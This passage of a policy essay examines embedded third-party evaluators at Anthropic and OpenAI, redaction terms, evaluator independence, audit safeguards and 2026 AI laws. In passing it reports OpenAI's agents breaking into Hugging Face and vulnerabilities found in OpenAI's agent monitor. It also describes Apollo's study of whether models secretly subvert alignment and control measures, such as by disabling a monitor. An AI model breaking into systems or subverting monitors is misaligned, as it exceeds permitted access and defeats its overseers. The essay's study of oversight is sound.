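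On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes adds that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. So even without editorial control, Anthropic seems able to decide how much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions readers see.

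Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is hard to repeat because nobody outside the company can redo a study of its private records.

The largest sums are in Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a consulting company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, more than twice the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. However, "capacity"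 could include hiring and software as well as assessments of Anthropic.

Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because the firm knows how organisations use AI in practice. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a report that a leading model is dangerous could make Accenture's other clients hesitate to adopt AI. Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on one developer, but Faculty could come to depend on this partnership for much of its work, so disclosing Faculty's income from Anthropic would be more informative than disclosing Accenture's.

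### OpenAI's four agreements

In mid-November 2026 OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says the evaluators get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

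Apollo is investigating whether models could secretly undermine the means by which OpenAI aligns and controls them, or do the same for their successors. It calls this subversion. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
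- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The approach gives readers a definite result for each claim, but the claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single record of a model disabling a monitor at work would disprove the third claim. Confirming it would require records of nearly all internal use. If Apollo sees only a small part of those records and finds no such case, the claim could still be false.

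METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can test checkpoints from the run and read the model's attempts and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. It sets its own priorities within the run, but this first phase doesn't cover other runs. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

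Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he's right. The work may make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire may still expect another offer from OpenAI.

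Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, including those for deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also use some of their own tests and tools.

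The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Permanent, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Safety practices, training and risk assessments | Whether models attempt subversion and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
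| Payment | No fee, but free tokens | Tools and computing from OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information but not veto conclusions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
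| Right to report redactions | Yes, under the terms of METR's November assessment | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these terms. The main reason to embed evaluators is to learn about models before the public gets them, and Transluce will study at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. The committee has some authority, but it is part of the organisation under assessment.

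Transluce also won the right to ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Outside evaluators often lack this right. Even if Transluce finds no problem, readers will know what it couldn't examine.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

The evaluators say OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo considers its terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another group, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

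OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and worries that the company is retreating from it to the weaker Accord commitments. He still welcomes the scheme, because the evaluators are credible, the investigations are valuable and nobody forced OpenAI to allow them.

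OpenAI has some reason to start with a short pilot, since four organisations are entering its offices at about the same time and a pilot can reveal security problems before outsiders get more sensitive records. Transluce expects a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. But these reasons only justify delaying broader access. Altman's promise would be easier to believe if OpenAI gave a date for employee-like access and listed the records included.

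### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge, so it doesn't fully test the arrangement that followed the pledge. It does show what happens when an evaluator has extensive access and the developer can redact the evidence.

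To estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, METR interviewed about fifteen of the company's employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

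Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself, but it saw their scores and learned when each model had become available to most employees. Launch dates would have been a misleading measure of progress because staff may use a model for months before its release, and some models are never released.

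Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

METR measured the change partly with an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's version of this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval includes only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty varied, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

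Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

It was even harder to work out how much of the increase came from AI. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run, or find that the idea was bad. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster progress.

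METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. With an 80% share, AI would be adding 0.24 times the old pace if the pace is now 1.3 times as fast, 0.8 times if it has doubled, and 1.6 times if it has tripled. These differences matter to anyone deciding how urgently to regulate AI research, but some of the evidence for which figure is right is confidential.

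METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power. Since METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power, estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful for checking its conclusion.

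Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If better methods have doubled the pace of progress, a competitor would want them, and publishing them could worsen the risk that METR was studying. The reason is also convenient, because the same information is commercially valuable. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. METR's table of the missing topics helps, but METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing a secret.

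METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The assessment is weaker evidence of whether METR could publish an unwelcome finding. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast might alarm safety researchers but attract investors. It also supported Amodei's argument for a slowdown, so Anthropic had little reason to block it.

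A better test would have been METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The result could have embarrassed a company that says it puts safety first, though there may be an innocent explanation for the cancellation. METR did at least tell readers about it.

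### Evidence from conversations with staff

Talking to employees is one of the main advantages of working inside a company, because they often know things that nobody has written down. But Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

An engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor stopped working for two weeks in August. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitor's logs, it can report the gap on that evidence. If it can't see the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it still can't report what the engineer said.

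The rule has some merit. Employees can misremember, exaggerate or know only part of a story, and a formal statement is stronger evidence than an informal remark because the company is accountable for it. The rule also stops an evaluator from basing an accusation on a single disgruntled source.

However, OpenAI can keep a damaging fact out of the report by declining to attest to it and withholding the records that would prove it. The request could also expose the source. If only three people knew about the broken monitor, OpenAI would know from a question about it that one of them had talked. Apollo could partly protect the engineer by asking for the logs of several monitors at once, if its agreed access covered them.

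### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, an evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no more details.

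Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. The three researchers wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI denied that it dismissed the three over safety concerns or for speaking out. It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called their conduct a "breach of trust", but did not say what information they had mishandled.

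The public can't tell which account is right. A company that admits outsiders has to limit what its staff share with them, and an employee who ignored those limits might reasonably lose their job. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees don't know which conversations with METR the company considered a breach, so they may avoid harmless ones too. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

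Evaluators depend on company staff to explain ambiguous records and to mention problems the evaluators wouldn't know to ask about. An employee who fears dismissal may answer only the exact question or refer it to a lawyer. The evaluator could then easily miss a problem even though the answers were accurate.

A developer could reduce this fear with a written rule that employees may answer any question within the scope of an assessment and won't be punished for honest answers. It could also allow interviews without managers present and let evaluators choose whom to interview. If OpenAI adopted such a rule, its new evaluators would be more likely to hear about problems before they became incidents.

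### Dependence on the host company

Embedded evaluators can find faults that outside testers couldn't find by prompting a finished model. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitored its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny notes that they found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI had used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

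The drawback is that evaluators rely on the company for more of their daily work. Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment, and OpenAI supplies devices to Transluce. This helps security by keeping confidential records on machines the company controls, but it could also let the company see which files an evaluator opens or read an unfinished draft. Evaluators should have a written promise that the company won't monitor their devices except to investigate a suspected security breach, and they should discuss their conclusions somewhere else.

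OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who enter its offices. Checking for security risks is reasonable, but the agreement also lets OpenAI screen for conflicts of interest, so the company under assessment helps decide who is impartial enough to assess it. Transluce could publish how many people OpenAI rejected, without naming them.

Working beside employees for months is also likely to create friendships, adding to the social ties that Gyges already considers too close.

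Careers are another source of pressure. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, the team member who had been in talks about a job received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR handled the conflict fairly well once it arose, but embedded staff will meet potential employers every day. Barring evaluators from joining the company for a year after an assessment would help, though it might make it harder to recruit people with the right skills.

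Commercial ties could matter as much as personal ones. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. It is now assessing whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive for subversion, so it may have to judge methods it helped to test. Apollo knows these methods better than most outsiders, but readers would have more confidence in a favourable finding if people who hadn't worked on the earlier project reviewed it.

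Evaluators' hopes for future access give developers further influence. Transluce wants deeper access in 2027, but the details aren't settled. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access to companies. An evaluator inside a company has more to lose than one with only an API account, because it has spent months learning the company's systems and can't use that knowledge anywhere else.

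Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. This happened even though the supervisors worked for a public authority and a bank couldn't send them away for asking awkward questions.

Amodei promised that METR's access would be permanent, but Anthropic could still end it unless the law comes to require developers to host evaluators, as some proposals would. Until then, a developer could make its promise more credible by signing a two- or three-year contract that lets the evaluator publish the reasons if the company ends it early.

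## Standards and laws to secure independence

Even a three-year contract binds only the developer that signs it. Evaluators, researchers and legislators have drafted rules that would depend less on a developer's goodwill. Some set conditions for evaluators, and others would require developers to give evaluators access.

### AEF-1

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations.

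AEF-1 calls for enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). This sensibly makes the access needed depend on the question being studied. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests may need only an account, while one looking for a hidden goal probably needs access to the model's internals. But an evaluator that wants the work can narrow its question until the access the developer offers is sufficient.

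People must recuse themselves from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly owns shares in the company being assessed. Kalkar and colleagues consider this strong guidance. Evaluators must also disclose whether a competitor of that company owns part of them and answer the question about current employment, which did not cover a METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 about embedded evaluators rules out any reward that depends on the findings. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators that a leading developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture had set up a business group in December 2025 to help its clients use Anthropic's models, so it seems to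 fail the condition on other business, which the Forum has no means of enforcing.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in AEF-1 with an invented case. A man leaves the AI company he co-founded, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluator with money from a charity whose founder invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job. He also worries that he would lose the next evaluation if his report were harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 deals poorly with family ties, job offers, donors' investments and the hope of future access.

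Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The checklist could cover job discussions and any work for the developer in the past two years. The family rule could include siblings, whom US auditing rules exclude from "immediate family". Evaluators could ask large donors to state their holdings in AI companies. The hope of future access is harder to address, because disclosure cannot make a developer invite an evaluator back. Adan and colleagues recommend written access terms that last several years and specify how renewal works. These would help, but the developer would have to agree to them.

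AEF-1 therefore reduces evaluators' personal stakes in a developer and lets readers know about some of those that remain. The developer can still choose a less scrupulous evaluator or not use one at all.

### Safeguards from financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues want safeguards that someone other than the evaluator enforces. Most of these have precedents in the rules for American accountants, which Congress tightened after Enron collapsed. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit the other services an evaluator can provide.

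| Safeguard | In US financial auditing | Proposal for AI | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies publish what they pay their auditor | Compulsory disclosure of financial ties | The ties themselves |
| Cooling-off period | A firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on its audit within the past year | Waiting periods for moves in both directions | Hopes of a job once the period ends |
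| Limits on other services | Auditors can't sell most other services to an audit client | No advice or repair work for the company under assessment | The fee for the evaluation |
| Oversight of auditors | A national board inspects auditors and can punish them | A non-profit "auditor of auditors" | The developer's control of access |

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. The government would approve its standards, but the body would work as fast as the private sector and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor that asks for less.

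Inspection exposes poor work. In 2023 the PCAOB found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the accounting firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure probably overstates the failure rate across the profession. Still, large and experienced firms were doing inadequate work two decades after the reform. An AI inspector would have a harder job because AI evaluators, unlike accountants, do not agree on what counts as adequate evidence.

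A more basic limit of the comparison is that American public companies, like the plants in Gujarat, must by law be audited. Until a law requires AI audits, tighter rules for auditors could lead developers to commission fewer audits.

### Independent verification organisations

Several laws and bills would let a public body decide who counts as an independent evaluator. They call these evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria.

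In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues published a detailed design for such a system. One body would license IVOs for particular kinds of work and review their quality, but would not conduct evaluations itself. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from companies, choose an IVO for each job and pay it.

If a developer had to show that its new model accepts shutdown, licensed IVOs would bid for the job. Each would submit a plan naming the question, the version of the model and the evidence it needs, and a committee would choose between them. The developer could object only to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. If it then refused to hand over the model's logs, an arbitrator could order it to. If the logs still didn't arrive, the IVO would report that it had too little evidence to judge, so the developer couldn't pass by withholding records.

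The administrator would pay the IVO in stages for completing its plan, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A bonus for each failure would give the IVO a reason to report trivial ones.

This works only if the fees are compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so the company can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

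If backed by a legal duty, the design would end a developer's control over who evaluates it, what evaluators earn and what they see. It would do less to secure publication. The company, the licensing body and, where necessary, a regulator or court would get the full report. The public would get a statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limits, plus anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. METR already publishes far more than this about Anthropic. A law based on the design should treat the public statement as a minimum and let the IVO publish anything that isn't a genuine secret.

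### How a licensing system could be captured

Kalkar and colleagues warn that licensed evaluators (IVOs) could look independent and still work largely on developers' terms. If companies chose and paid their own IVOs, lenient ones would get more repeat business. Developers can also influence what IVOs look for. Most of the laws and bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that this neglects more common harms, such as those from a flawed system for screening job applicants. An IVO could therefore do its assigned checks carefully without ever examining the issues that matter most to the public.

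Evaluators and developers' staff also share professional networks and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". The licensing body could come under political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a non-governmental body might do the licensing, as one already does for American engineering degrees.

They are right about fees and shared networks. Their case for immediately widening the work to everyday harms is less convincing, because that would spread a small number of evaluators over a much larger field. They also have an interest in the outcome, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI in everyday use, and two of them run an initiative that provides the kind of testing they recommend.

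### What binds developers in December 2026

Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. So far, very few laws require them.

The EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing to a current duty. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have their most capable models tested by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as by their own staff. A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is if it looks for a qualified evaluator early on, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is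 acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Retesting every minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and developers can't hire qualified evaluators if there are none. But the developer first decides whether each exception applies, and a public call with a low fee or a harsh NDA might well attract nobody suitable. The AI Office could challenge such a search, although it would need a clear idea of who is qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the AI Office held on that question.

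Signing is also optional, and Meta refused in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The Act requires it to evaluate its models but not to use outside evaluators. The Office's own testers may get more access than outside evaluators do, since draft rules would give them any level of access that a developer's employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

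Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

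SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues note that the definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's actions outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in began during an evaluation, so the law did not require a report.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties to publish a framework and report incidents, and likewise doesn't require an outside evaluation.

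Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" from 2028 (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developers. However, the law does not say who decides which auditors qualify, and each developer picks its own. The audit checks compliance with the law, which mainly requires the developer to write and follow a safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

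The table separates these enacted measures from the main federal proposals, and draws partly on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American legislation.

| Measure | Status | Duty to undergo outside evaluation | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer, under the Code's criteria |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Nobody |
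| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | No | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Yearly | Nobody named |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, would-be IVOs need approval by 2028 | No | State Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted as a pilot | No | State Department of Consumer Protection |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice a year | CAISI |
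| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Twice a year | US Department of Commerce |

California and Connecticut have created licences for evaluators but do not yet require anyone to use a licensed evaluator. This gives the states time to learn how to judge evaluators. In Connecticut, a company that volunteers for assessment can use a favourable result to help defend a civil case. A favourable result is therefore worth money to the company, which is a good reason not to let it choose its own assessor.

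The federal proposals would bind developers more firmly, but neither is close to becoming law. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when it ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress and have promised to make AI a priority. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes one professor who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass and another who thinks some Republicans might cooperate.

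### Rules that developers draft

Developers are among the most active authors of proposed rules. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for federal legislation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
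- Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successor.
- The law would moderate how quickly AI advances across the whole industry.

The second and third principles would remove a developer's power to refuse access, which voluntary standards leave in place. Legislators would still have to decide who pays the testers, who assigns them and what a developer may redact.

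Anthropic has an interest in these rules. It already hosts embedded evaluators and has adopted a 14-day waiting period, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a competitor that does neither. An industry-wide speed limit could also protect whichever company is ahead. However, the same law would let the government block Anthropic's own models. Amodei also concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that does not go along with the others could endanger the public.

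Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. These terms are good, and stricter than those Anthropic has with Accenture.

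Kalkar and colleagues report that a bill Anthropic pitched to Congress in October would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An evaluator can seldom show that a catastrophe is imminent, so under that bill even a very worrying report might have no consequences. Amodei's November outline uses a better test, "unacceptable risk."

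The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the organisations that would assess developers. If Congress adopted pre-emption first, OpenAI would be free of some state rules before any federal assessor could replace them. Anthropic says federal law should override state law only where the federal rules are at least as strict.

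Developers know more than legislators about how their models work, so ignoring their drafts would be foolish. It is useful to check which parts of a draft the developer has worked out in detail and which it has left for later.

### Legal protection for evaluators

Evaluators who test a public model without permission may have to break the developer's terms of use. For example, to find out whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, they have to ask it to, which the terms usually prohibit. The developer can close their accounts, and in the United States it might also threaten to sue under laws against computer misuse.

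A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who do such testing in good faith. It would have to cover both lawsuits and account closures. A promise not to sue is little use if an automatic filter keeps closing an evaluator's accounts, so the developer also needs a quick way to recognise genuine testers and restore their access. Speakers at a workshop hosted by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, also called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

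Brundage and colleagues would protect only evaluators who follow established good practice, such as telling the developer about a dangerous flaw before telling the public. They also warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. The Great American AI Act risks creating such a gap, because it would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. People harmed by a dangerous model would then have little legal recourse against an IVO that carelessly approved it. Protecting IVOs from developers that dislike their reports is valuable, but that protection needn't cover negligence towards the public.

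A contract like OpenAI's can stop evaluators with private access from warning a government without the developer's approval. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are a developer's own employees and work on safety risks, so METR's staff would not qualify. EU law also protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. It is less clear whether an evaluator that takes no payment counts as a supplier.

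American securities law offers a good model. Since 2011, it has barred companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar rule for AI could void any contract term that stops an evaluator from reporting a serious danger to a named government agency. The agency would keep trade secrets confidential, so developers would lose little. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious concerns to the government when a company's own oversight has failed to resolve them.

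These protections would remove the threat of a lawsuit, but a developer could still quietly leave the evaluator out of testing its next release. They therefore work best alongside a rule requiring developers to give access to evaluators they don't choose.

### Objections to compulsory assessment

Critics doubt that there are enough evaluators for compulsory assessments. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If a law required studies of that size in four risk areas at five developers, twice a year, the 40 studies would take roughly 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 people working full time for 46 weeks a year.

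That is a small part of the few hundred people in the field at the end of 2025, so the total number of evaluators needn't prevent a law that covers only the largest developers. The shortage is more serious within each speciality. Cooling-off periods would also exclude some of the best-qualified people for a year or more. Legislators could phase in the duty, starting with the risks for which evaluators and methods already exist, and let several small organisations share an evaluation.

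Compulsory audits could also become a formality. An evaluator that must complete 40 assessments a year will probably standardise them, and developers will learn what the standard version misses. Results also go out of date because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding lapse automatically under specified conditions, such as the developer retraining the model.

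Kalkar and colleagues suggest a better protection against box-ticking, borrowed from forensic science. Some forensic laboratories receive test cases mixed in with their ordinary work, so staff don't know when they are being tested. An AI licensing body could do the same by having a developer train a model with a hidden fault and send it to evaluators as if it were a normal release. Evaluators who repeatedly missed such faults would lose their licence. This would measure whether they can find problems, which a review of their paperwork cannot do.

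Developers can fairly object that a compulsory scheme would force them to show secrets to organisations they hadn't chosen. A licensing body could address this by vetting evaluators' staff and systems and withdrawing the licence of any evaluator that leaked secrets. It would judge evaluators' security more impartially than the developer would.

Small developers might struggle to pay for audits, which could entrench the largest companies. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act deal with this by covering only large developers. If the duty were later extended to smaller ones, a sliding scale of fees would help. But a small company could also train a dangerous model, such as one that is unusually good at biology, so legislators could let a regulator add individual models to the scheme.

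Capture by government is harder to prevent. Both federal proposals would give licensing powers to the Commerce Department or to CAISI, which is part of the department, and the White House has been increasing its control over CAISI. An administration that wanted favourable findings about American AI could license friendly evaluators or delay renewing the licences of critical ones. This risk would be smaller if the licensing body's members had fixed terms, the body published reasons for each decision, and evaluators could appeal to a court. But courts are slow, and an evaluator that lost its licence might run out of money before winning its appeal.

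Bak-Coleman instead fears capture by a closed professional circle. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at a charitable funder. If licences were based on the Forum's standard, its members could be writing the entry requirements for their competitors.

Evaluators can fairly reply that people with no experience of AI companies would miss a great deal, and that AEF-1 exists only because the Forum's members wrote it. But neither point means that the Forum's members must control the licences. Accountants, security specialists and people from industries that use AI could hold most of the seats on a licensing body and take technical advice from evaluators. The body could also reserve some contracts for new organisations, which would gradually increase the number of evaluators.
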